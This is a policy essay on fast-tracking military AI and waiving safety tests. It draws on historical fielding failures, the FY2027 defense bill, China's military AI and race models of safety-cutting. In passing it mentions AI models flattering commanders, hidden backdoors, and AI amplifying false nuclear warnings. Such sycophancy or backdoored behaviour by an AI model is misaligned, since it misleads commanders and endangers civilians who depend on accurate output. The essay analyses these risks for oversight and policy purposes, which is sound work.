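Once engineers have rated a hazard on the matrix in MIL-STD-882, Pentagon acquisition policy determines who may accept the risk. A program manager may accept a Low or Medium risk. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, may accept a Serious risk, but only the service's top acquisition official may accept a High one. A user representative must also formally agree to Serious and High risks. Whoever accepts the risk must do so before the system exposes anyone to the hazard.

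The standard has a separate procedure for software because engineers can't easily estimate how often a program will fail. They grade each program by how much control it has and how bad the worst outcome could be, and the grade determines how thoroughly they must analyze and test it. Any of that work they leave undone counts as a risk that somebody has to accept. The table shows the levels when the worst outcome is a death.

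| What the software does | Risk if the required work is incomplete | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, with no time for anyone to intervene | High | Service acquisition chief |
| Acts, but a person or an independent safeguard has time to intervene | High | Service acquisition chief |
| Supplies critical information or commands, with several independent safeguards behind it | Serious | Program executive officer |
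| Supplies information for a decision, and no one has to act on it to prevent an accident | Medium | Program manager |

Who can accept missing tests therefore depends largely on how a program classifies a targeting aid. A vendor would put it in the bottom row because it only informs an officer, who makes the decision. The program manager could then accept the missing tests without asking anyone more senior. A safety engineer could reply that the bottom row is for harmless advice, and that an officer with 17 seconds for each target is hardly an independent safeguard. On that view, accepting the missing tests is a decision for the service's top leadership.

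The US Army normally certifies that a new item is safe, suits its purpose and comes with spare parts and training before units receive it. A commander facing an unexpected threat can ask for the item sooner through an urgent materiel release. Army testers still have to confirm that soldiers can use it safely under stated conditions, and they report what it can and can't do. The commander accepts the known shortcomings. Because the release answers one commander's request, it does not make the item standard equipment for the whole Army. A related procedure, conditional release, is for items with defects that the Army expects to fix, and it requires a "get-well plan" with a date for each repair.

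The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Pentagon policy sets four safety standards, and the first requires positive measures to keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion. An emergency provision in Air Force rules permits extraordinary steps to protect or move a weapon when a sudden event, such as an accident, a natural disaster or combat, leaves a crew without the people or equipment the rules require. A crew could use it to get a bomb away from a burning aircraft. The provision would be hard to apply to a fear that China might field a better warning system in two years.

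### What a sound waiver records

Suppose a headquarters wants to start using a language model next week to translate intercepted calls, but testers have tried it only on standard Arabic. A sound waiver would state that the model may mistranslate the local dialect and that nobody knows how often. It would name one officer who accepts the risk and answers for it. It would limit how staff use the translations, for example by letting them decide which calls a linguist hears first but not nominate a target. It would expire, perhaps after 90 days or when the vendor changes the model, whichever comes first.

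An emergency waiver's expiry date is important because without one, nobody has to finish the tests, and the temporary arrangement becomes permanent. Linking the expiry date to the model version also matters, since test results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

An official can also get the model into service by changing the standard. If the requirement is 97% correct translations and the model reaches 90%, the official can waive the requirement for 90 days or lower it to 90%. The model makes the same errors either way, but if the requirement is lowered, the model complies and nobody has to accept a risk, warn the linguists or repair anything. The next vendor then needs to reach only 90% too.

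Some standards are too strict or measure the wrong thing. Officials should change them, but they should base the change on evidence and apply it to every system, not only the one that has just failed. Complaints about slow waivers are also fair, because a form that takes six months is useless in a war. The four entries above would fit on one page, so requiring them should add little delay.

Repeated waivers can lower a standard without anyone rewriting it. In 1985 NASA placed a launch constraint on the space shuttle because hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in its booster rockets. A manager then waived the constraint for one flight after another, and each safe landing made the damage look more normal. Challenger broke up in January 1986 after a seal failed. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could do the same, since it meets monthly and his January memo does not specify what evidence it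 needs.

### The Moon over Thule

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried to build radars that could detect missiles coming over the Arctic. The Air Force hired the main contractor early in 1958, and the first site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating around the start of October 1960. On 5 October it reported a large missile attack. In the usual account, the computers at NORAD calculated a 99.9% certainty of attack.

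The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. A radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to come back, and an echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the Thule radar had sent dozens more pulses. The computer timed the echo from a recent pulse instead of the one that had caused it, so an object about 240,000 miles away seemed to be a few thousand miles away. Officers at NORAD were doubtful, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the Moon.

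The designers knew about the Moon, but nobody had listed it as a hazard, so nobody had accepted the risk. A paper review might have missed it again. A few weeks of trials, with the output going only to engineers, would probably have caught the problem, because the Moon rises every day and passes through its full range of positions in about 27 days. The country would have waited a few more weeks for a kind of warning it had never had.

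The same method would suit a language model in a command post. The model could process live data for a month while the staff worked as usual, without acting on its answers. Evaluators could then compare those answers with the staff's. The trial would miss rare failures, as every short trial does, but it would expose the model to ordinary conditions that its developers had not thought of.

### A warhead that might not explode

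After Sputnik, the Navy also brought forward the Polaris submarine missile by several years. The first submarine to carry it, USS George Washington, left on patrol in November 1960. Its missiles carried a new warhead, the W47.

Designers want a warhead to be "one-point safe", meaning that it will not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire or crash. The United States had stopped full nuclear tests in late 1958 under a moratorium, so the designers of the W47 could not use them to find out whether it was one-point safe. Instead they added a mechanical safing device, a wire containing neutron-absorbing material that filled the warhead's hollow core and prevented a chain reaction. A small motor would pull the wire out once the missile was in flight.

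In storage the wire corroded and became brittle. It could snap or jam when the motor pulled it, leaving enough wire inside to make the warhead a dud. Engineers discovered this some years after the first patrol. Histories of the weapon give estimates that half to three quarters of the warheads might have failed, and the government had to rebuild them.

In a live test in May 1962, the submarine Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile whose warhead exploded as intended over the Pacific. But at the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. If three quarters of the warheads had been duds then, the test would still have had a one in four chance of succeeding. The wires also had less time to decay by 1962 than they would later, so even many early tests could have been falsely reassuring.

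This case gives some support to defenders of fast fielding. The Soviet Union did not know about the wires, so the submarines presumably deterred it anyway. The fault was in a safety device, which shows that a safeguard added under pressure can break the system. Haste was also not entirely to blame, since the moratorium would have prevented nuclear tests however slowly the designers worked. The moratorium ended in September 1961, ten months after the first patrol, but nobody could have known that in advance.

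Still, the case is evidence against the claim that systems fielded early will work well enough to secure an advantage. In a war, commanders would have based their plans on warheads that mostly didn't work. A broken weapon can still deter while it sits unused in its tube, which isn't true of a targeting model that staff use every day.

### Petrov and the Oko satellites

Oko was a Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The first test satellite went up in 1972, and many of the early satellites failed within months. The Soviet military put the system on combat duty in 1982. On the night of 26 September 1983, computers at a control center south of Moscow reported, with the highest level of confidence, that one American missile had been launched, and then four more.

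Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later said that an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him, that ground radars had detected nothing, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Investigators blamed sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellites' detectors. The satellites viewed the missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space.

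The claim that leaders put Oko into service before it was ready comes mainly from Petrov and David Hoffman, an American journalist who interviewed him. The claim is plausible because the fault appeared so soon. But ten years passed between the first satellite and combat duty, so probably only the last step was rushed. It is also uncertain how near the world came to war. If Petrov had reported the alarm as real, his report would have gone up the chain of command, where others would also have looked for confirmation from the ground radars.

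The more useful lesson is that users need to know a system's faults. Petrov was an engineer who had worked on the system's instructions and knew its weaknesses. He told interviewers that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to follow orders, and that it was lucky he had the shift. A written notice to every duty officer, listing the known faults and requiring confirmation from radar, would not have depended on luck. Few of Maven's current users could know as much about its language model as Petrov knew about his satellites.

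### Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

The best case for fielding equipment quickly comes from the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP). By 2005 roadside bombs were killing many American troops in Iraq, most of whom traveled in Humvees. A Humvee's flat floor is close to the ground and takes the full force of a blast from below, and extra side armor doesn't change that. MRAPs sit higher and have a V-shaped hull that directs the blast outwards. Southern African armies had used the design since the 1970s.

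Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 such vehicles in February 2005. Little happened for almost two years. In January 2007 the Pentagon signed contracts with several manufacturers at once, and in May Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP his top purchasing priority. More than a thousand were in Iraq by the end of the year. The Pentagon eventually bought over 27,000, and the program cost more than $40 billion.

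The Pentagon ordered vehicles while testing was still under way, but it tested blast protection first. Testers set off explosions under early vehicles at a proving ground, and the Pentagon dropped designs that did badly. It postponed longer tests of reliability and performance in the field. This order was sensible because blast protection was the reason for buying the vehicles. The equivalent for a targeting model would be to test, before fielding it, how often it lists civilian buildings as targets, and to leave the screen layout for later.

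Postponing those questions did cause harm. MRAPs were tall and heavy, with a high center of gravity, and they rolled over when a road edge or a small bridge collapsed. The Marine Corps counted 66 MRAP accidents between late 2007 and June 2008, and nearly 40 were rollovers. Some soldiers drowned when their vehicles went into canals. Other vehicles caught low power lines, which could electrocute the crew. The services issued warnings, modified the vehicles and used simulators to train troops to escape when upside down. In 2009, the Pentagon bought a lighter version for Afghanistan, where the roads were worse.

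The number of lives the vehicles saved is disputed. Army figures put the casualty rate in an attack at 6% for MRAPs and 22% for armored Humvees, which would mean that the MRAP prevented almost three quarters of the casualties. By 2012 the program's estimate of lives saved had reportedly reached 40,000. That figure can't describe what would really have happened, because about 6,600 Americans had died in both wars from all causes. To reach 40,000, one has to assume that most people in an attacked vehicle would otherwise have died, and that commanders would have kept sending Humvees down the same roads.

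The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. They compared units as their vehicles changed and found that replacing light vehicles with armored Humvees saved lives at a reasonable cost. Replacing those with MRAPs, which cost about three times as much, did not measurably reduce deaths further. Pentagon officials rejected the study, which used unclassified data. Both methods have weaknesses. Violence in Iraq fell sharply from mid-2007 for other reasons, which makes any vehicle that arrived then look more effective than it was. But commanders may also have sent MRAPs on the most dangerous routes, which would hide their benefit. Given the physics and the experience of crews, it is likely that the vehicles saved lives, probably hundreds or low thousands, but that range is only a judgment.

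The delay bears directly on the claim that assurance gives away the advantage. The department took 27 months to treat the urgent request as a priority, whereas the first blast tests took a few months. In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general criticized the department for not acting, although it had known about the threat and about suitable vehicles before the war. Skipping every test would have saved only a small part of the lost time. Hegseth lists testing alongside contracts and paperwork as a barrier to speed, but in this program paperwork was a far larger barrier than testing.

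### What separates the good case from the bad ones

| Case | Did anyone accept the risk openly? | Could people undo a failure? | Did users know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar | No, since nobody had foreseen it | Yes, until leaders acted on the alarm | They knew it was new, but not about the Moon |
| W47 warhead | Partly, because designers knew what they could not test | Yes, by rebuilding the warheads over several years | Crews could not have detected it |
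| Oko satellites | Not publicly | Not after a launch | Petrov did, from his own experience |
| MRAP | Yes, the defense secretary did | Mostly, through repairs and training, but not for those who died | Yes, though some warnings followed accidents |

The MRAP does best in every column. The table leaves out another advantage, which is that the soldiers who might die in a rollover were also the ones the hull protected from bombs. They could weigh one danger against the other, and most crews wanted the vehicle. With a targeting model, civilians near the target bear much of the risk, and a commander can't accept it for them the way a crew accepts its own.

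Software is easy to withdraw, which is a reason to field it early. An office can switch off a bad model in a day, while the Navy took years to rebuild its warheads. But a model's mistakes may have permanent effects even if the model is switched off. A mistranslated supply request wastes an hour, so a short waiver for a model that handles such requests seems reasonable. Nobody can recall a missile after it is fired, or undo a false warning once a government has launched in response. For models used in firing or warning systems, a waiver's expiry date limits how long the risk lasts but not how bad a single failure would be.

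### The cases nobody remembers

Three of these four systems are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often hurried systems fail. Suppose a military rushes 100 systems into service and ten fail badly. If historians write about nine of the failures but only five of the 90 successes, a reader will find 14 cases and conclude that 64% of hurried systems fail, when the true figure is 10%.

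Some systems fielded in a hurry have worked. Early in 1991 the US Air Force wanted a bomb that could reach deeply buried Iraqi bunkers. Engineers built one in a few weeks, partly from surplus gun barrels, and tested it only twice before aircrews dropped two in the last days of the war. One missed, and the other penetrated the bunker. The risk was small, since a dud would have left the Iraqis no better off.

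Some systems have failed even though nobody rushed them. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the Navy had developed in the 1930s. To save money, the Navy had hardly ever fired one with a live warhead. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic trigger was unreliable, and its contact trigger often failed on a direct hit. Captains complained from the first weeks of the war. The bureau responsible blamed the crews, and the Navy did not fix the last major fault until the autumn of 1943.

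The Mark 14 suggests that how long a program took matters less than whether anyone tested what could fail and listened to the users. Rushed programs probably skip such tests more often, but these few cases can't prove it. The Army has records of its urgent releases, and a researcher could count how many it later made standard, how many it withdrew and how many injured someone. That would give a failure rate instead of a few famous stories, though releases of armor and radios would be an imperfect guide to language models.

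### Where the 2027 defense act stands

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2027 could turn some of these principles into law, but the House and Senate wrote different versions and had not agreed on a final text by early December 2026.

The Senate committee's version goes further on testing. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it would write into law the review process for autonomous weapons now set by Pentagon Directive 3000.09, and would add testing criteria. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Those records would help investigators determine whether AI had recommended a strike, a question Central Command could not answer about its own strikes. The committee would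 also set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The Pentagon's operational test office would be responsible for checking that these systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries." That is the right kind of test, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The Senate bill would also create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to an unofficial summary, PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the head of that command would be the main authority for operational tests of such systems. If so, the organization that wants the systems would also test them, which would make a strong independent test office even more important.

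Under another provision listed in PolicyRisk, contractors that use AI would have to submit a machine-readable list of its components before they win a contract and update the list within 48 hours of a change. An official could then see when a waiver for one version of a model no longer applied.

The House bill is less detailed. It would tell the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, which leaves the result largely to the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes two further measures: a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of AI models on the department's platforms. The incident program would cover development and testing as well as operations, so it could catch some faults before a system is used in war.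 Whether the faster approval process would also be weaker depends on the evidence it requires.

Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Congress last year required the Pentagon to report such waivers to the defense committees, with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. The expected duration is something like an expiry date, but the summary lists no requirement to report known hazards or name an owner. The rule applies to autonomous weapons, so it would probably not cover a targeting aid whose recommendations a person approves.

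A looser directive would make this reporting rule nearly useless. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. If the new version demands less, the Pentagon will need fewer waivers and have less to report, even though the weapons are no safer. The Senate's approach would prevent this by putting the requirements in statute. Hegseth's board could then waive them only if Congress wrote a waiver into the act.

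The Senate text would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out. The prohibition would have made no difference at Thule or in Petrov's control center, because in both cases machines gave a false warning and people still made the decision. To address false warnings, Congress would need to require testing of warning systems.

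Politics may decide the outcome more than the merits do. The House passed its bill on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), or 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate never debated its version, because a motion to begin failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, so committee staff have been negotiating a compromise instead. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a bipartisan push to add limits on selling AI chips to China, another issue for the negotiators to settle. The next day, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that talks were nearly finished and that leaders might combine the act with a bill to fund the government.

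If Congress does not pass the act by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in November and would then write the next version. Senator Jack Reed, whose bill is the main basis for the Senate's AI provisions, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Missing the deadline would therefore delay the testing rules, but not necessarily end them. In the meantime, the Pentagon would keep its current power to waive its own requirements.

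## Evidence about China and the cost of delay

An official who drops a test for the sake of urgency is betting that the time saved is worth more than the failures the test would have prevented. Let *m* be the number of months by which dropping the test brings the system into service, *V* the value of having it for a month, *q* the increase in the chance of a serious failure, and *C* the cost of that failure. Dropping the test pays only if

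*m* × *V* > *q* × *C*

The number *m* is how much later the system would enter service with the test than without it, which may differ from the length of the test. If an office needs six months to clean its data and get network approval, and a three-month test can run at the same time, dropping the test saves no time.

### An office tool and a warning aid

Suppose a supply office wants a language model to draft replies to routine queries. The model would save 1,000 clerks ten hours a month each, and only a three-month test is delaying it. Skipping the test adds a 20% chance that the model gets part numbers wrong so often that the office has to switch it off and spend 50,000 hours correcting orders.

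Now suppose a warning center wants a model that helps officers assess sensor data. Assume, with invented numbers, that the test takes six months, that the chance of accidental nuclear war is 1 in 10,000 a year, and that a sound model would cut that chance by a tenth. Assume also that skipping the test adds a 5% chance of a hidden fault that doubles the risk for two years before anyone finds it.

| | Office tool | Nuclear warning aid |
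|---|---|---|
| Gain from fielding early | 30,000 hours | 1 in 200,000 less chance of war |
| Cost if the fault occurs | 50,000 hours | 1 in 5,000 more chance of war |
| Added chance of the fault | 20% | 5% |
| Expected cost | 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 more chance of war |
| Fault chance at which the two balance | 60% | 2.5% |

The office should start now unless it is very pessimistic about the model, because a bad model would only cause some rework. The warning center should wait, but the margin is small. The two quantities it has to compare are both chances of the same war, so it can compare them without judging how bad the war would be. But the answer depends on whether the chance of a hidden fault is above or below 2.5%, and no one could estimate that without doing the test.

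A defender of speed could assume a longer test. If it took three years, the gain from skipping it would rise to about 1 in 33,000, and fielding the model at once would be the better choice. Long tests have a downside, even in nuclear warning. The warning center could avoid part of this downside by running the model alongside its officers without showing them the output.

### Kalra and Groves on waiting for better cars

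The best worked-out case for not waiting comes from road safety. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra calls holding out for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good". In 2017 Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tested these policies in 500 scenarios, which differed in how the cars were introduced, how fast people adopted them and how fast they improved. In the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths under any conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

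Very little of this gain comes in the first years. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. If cars that were 10% safer had driven a tenth of all miles, they would have saved about 350 lives. The large gains have to come later, as more people buy the cars and the cars get better. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that putting cars on the road sooner lets them improve sooner.

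The first difficulty in applying this to war is that the model assumes cars that are already safer than human drivers. Kalra and Susan Paddock had calculated that proving a small improvement takes so many miles of driving that even a road regulator would have to take the 10% partly on trust. For targeting and warning, nobody has published evidence that foundation models do any better than current staff.

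Learning is also harder in war. A wrongly chosen target is often harder to find than a crashed car, and an enemy, unlike a road, changes to defeat the system. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment (2026), both sides in Ukraine have devised new measures and countermeasures within weeks, so lessons from one month may mislead in the next. A defender could reply that this is a reason to field the models early, since only use against a real enemy shows how that enemy will respond. That is a good argument for trying out drones and jammers, but a poor one for nuclear warning, because there should never be enough real attacks to learn from.

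Finally, Kalra and Groves's model does not include a rival country. In the model, human drivers cause the deaths that occur while regulators wait, so it supports the reply that people err too. It does not support the reply about China unless someone can show what China would gain during the wait.

### Whether certification causes the delay

Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and "trusted operational use", where most AI programs get stuck. He said a battlefield system needs clean data, secure places to run, clear authorities, auditability, human accountability and integration with old systems.

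Auditability and accountability are part of assurance, so Estes's list gives defenders of speed some support. The other items on it would remain even if the Pentagon abolished every safety test, and so would some problems he did not list. For example, OpenAI's models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so troops cannot use them in equipment that has lost its connection.

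The Cipher Brief also argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI, and that a lead of a few months in models is therefore "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint". It presents this as a warning against complacency, but the same reasoning applies to a few months of testing. If absorption takes three years, a three-month test adds at most a twelfth to that time, and nothing if it runs alongside the other work.

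Estes makes a better case for moving quickly. He says that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys faster, has better operational data and is willing to use AI in real work. On this view, the department should start connecting data and training staff immediately. It can do most of that with a model not yet cleared to recommend targets.

### China's timetable and the gap in models

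In its assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the "most capable competitor" in AI and thinks it aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. China is adopting AI at scale, at home and abroad, with a large pool of talent, extensive data and government money. This supports the premise that China is trying to lead in AI, but the assessment's section on AI does not estimate what the Chinese military has in service.

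The same section describes the risks of military and intelligence uses and calls for careful engineering to reduce those risks "before they are broadly deployed". Two months earlier, Hegseth had told the department that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

Urgency also depends on when a war might come. The agencies judged that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. Chinese officials recognize that an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure, and the Chinese military is making "steady but uneven progress" on the capabilities it would need. A critic in The National Interest objects that the assessment understates China's strategy towards Taiwan (*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, 2026). Intentions can change faster than a military can buy equipment,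 so a planner shouldn't rely on a forecast for one year. But if the agencies are right, a test lasting three or six months is unlikely to decide a war over Taiwan.

By some assessments, China's open models trail the best American ones by three to six months, and The Cipher Brief reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates about seven. American experts cited in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on New York Times reporting, say China is six months or less behind in models but several years behind in the advanced chips that run them. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec warns that China also has models it does not release, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

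If the best Chinese models are six months behind American ones, the Pentagon could test a model for three months and still be about three months ahead, even if the Chinese military fielded its best model untested on the day it was finished. With a three-month gap, the two would be level. This compares only general ability, and a year of testing would put the American model behind. But the present lead seems large enough to allow some testing.

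### What Chinese officers write about unreliable AI

In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles about AI published by the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), along with public statements by senior officers. The PLA wants AI mainly to speed up the kill chain, and its authors hope for a historic chance to overtake the United States.

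The articles also contain many of the complaints that American safety engineers make. Some authors worry that there is too little real data on underwater conditions and air combat to train reliable systems. Others write about hallucinations, hidden backdoors and enemy signals designed to deceive a model. Some fear that models will make errors so unlike human ones that users overlook them, which is close to Khlaaf and West's argument. One pair of authors expects AI to change the fog of war without removing it.

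Wang and colleagues found reports of several units using AI in warehouses and supply, and many stories about AI in training. They found only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions and teams of cooperating machines, with no concrete applications or published results. This is weak support for the premise that China is already fielding comparable systems, but the evidence is incomplete. The review ended in July 2025, the researchers could sometimes read only an abstract, and a military has good reason to keep its best systems out of journals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that academic articles may not represent what units do.

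Purchasing records are a better sign of intent. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, surveillance and targeting. A request shows that an office wants something and may have money for it, but not that a company delivered it or that it worked. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, an earlier study from the same Georgetown center, CSET, used 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to describe the obstacles that Chinese defense experts saw. Its researchers also caution that it is hard even to establish where each military stands, let alone compare them directly.

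PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, has continued to raise concerns. According to the South China Morning Post, it called the tendency of AI models to flatter users and endorse obvious errors a "severe threat" to command decisions. The newspaper has also promised for years that AI will not replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that the PLA can keep that promise.

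Engineers everywhere begin papers by describing a problem that they then offer to solve, so a long list of worries does not show that the PLA is moving slowly. Still, the articles do not support the idea that China ignores reliability while Americans worry about it. If Chinese officers are right that unreliable AI would hurt them in battle, the side that learns to test these systems well gains an advantage.

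### Speed in the Iran campaign

The war with Iran offers the only large-scale evidence on what speed achieves. The campaign reached 13,000 targets in its first month, but by July Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November the war remained unresolved, and Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. O'Connor (2026) recounts this history in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* and quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, who thinks "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

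Other writers have reached similar verdicts. Turse (2026) wrote in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again, even with the help of AI.

These verdicts do not prove that speed was useless. Bombing alone has often failed to produce political results, so the war might have gone just as badly, or worse, with slower planning. A quick first day may also have destroyed missiles that would have killed American troops, though nobody has published an estimate of how many. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up the kill chain but says analysts must know when to question its output.

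If the campaign's commanders had run short of targets by July without winning, finding targets faster could not have won the war by then. There was also time to check the first day's targets, because the United States chose the date of the attack and many of those targets had been on file for years. An extra week of checking in January would not have slowed the strikes in February and March.

Iran is also a poor stand-in for China, which could fire back in much greater numbers and would move and hide its launchers. Minutes might matter far more in the first hours of a war with China. A model would be useless in that war if it could not find moving, hidden launchers, which is a reason to test it against them.

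Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies current tasks can speed up these errors. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. The same checks would help determine how valuable speed is, because a strike on an empty building counts towards the 13,000 strikes but does not bring victory closer.

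### Chinese fears for their nuclear forces

In November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, military and civilian, which suggests that American speed affects what China does. The test has so far assumed that China moves at its own pace. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that military researchers worry that American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear missiles.

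According to La Nouvelle Tribune, a French-language news site, two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time for a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by building AI into nuclear decision systems. China has about 620 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, and depends on enough of them surviving a first strike. The New York Times suggests that the fear could make Beijing less willing to limit its arsenal.

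The studies describe fears and forecasts, and do not show that AI can find a mobile or hidden missile today. The article contains no official statement from Beijing. Chinese researchers may exaggerate an American threat to win funding for their own projects, as researchers elsewhere do. But the U.S. Intelligence Community describes a similar reaction to Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. It says Chinese officials probably fear that the shield would make Washington more willing to use force in a crisis.

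If the fear is real, Chinese leaders have a reason to launch on warning, before American missiles arrive. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is working towards this. A country that launches on warning depends on its sensors and the software that interprets them. This year, two Chinese military institutes published an analysis of the danger that AI will amplify false data. An American decision to hurry could therefore lead China to rush out a warning system that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack.

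The cost-of-delay test needs another term for this. In the invented warning example, suppose that fielding the American model early leads China to shorten its own decision time, which raises the chance of accidental war by 5% for two years. That adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected harm, as much as the hidden fault did, and brings the total to four times the gain.

Better testing would not remove this drawback, because the Chinese researchers fear an American system that works. A certificate showing that it finds missiles reliably would frighten them more. Their fears are a reason to limit what the system is used for and to hold talks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes American and Chinese experts who want both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. Leaders might then have minutes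 to decide whether the other side had attacked.

### Models of a race to cut safety

Economists and philosophers have modeled how two sides that both fear a disaster can still make one likely. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team's capability falls within a range of width μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's system avoids a disaster equals the winner's *s*.

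A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and each additional win is worth *e* × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut costs it *d*. The team stops cutting when gain and loss balance:

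*e* × *s* / μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ / (2*e*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so any higher result counts as 1. With more teams, their number replaces the 2.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability μ | Safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, two bitter rivals face even odds of a disaster that neither wants. The danger disappears if they hate each other half as much, or if capability counts for more than corner-cutting. It grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, so in this model a public estimate that China is six months behind could do harm.

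The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that there is one race with one winner, whereas armies keep updating their software for decades. The second is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, which is reasonable for a nuclear war but not for the bombing of a school. When an unsafe system mostly endangers foreign civilians, the side that deploys it has even less reason to be careful than the model implies.

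The most important assumption here is that safety work only slows a team down. Khlaaf and West reject this for military AI because they think unreliable systems lose battles. If they are right, a side that skips tests gains little or nothing, and its rival has no reason to copy it. The history of weapons built in a hurry partly supports them. Most of the Polaris warheads would have failed in a war, but the armored trucks worked.

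Other critics question how well the idea of a race fits. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, although it has grown a great deal since. But he thought fear of falling behind could lead countries to cut corners on testing. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) argued that competing developers can cooperate on safety if they trust one another and share the gains. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could itself encourage people to neglect safety.

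Writers on each side cite the other. Hegseth justifies moving fast by pointing to how fast adversaries are moving, and scholars at a Chinese military university, quoted by Wang and colleagues, warn that AI-enabled weapons might start an arms race. But no one has yet found a record of a Chinese official dropping a test because of something the United States did, so the danger the model describes is plausible but unconfirmed.

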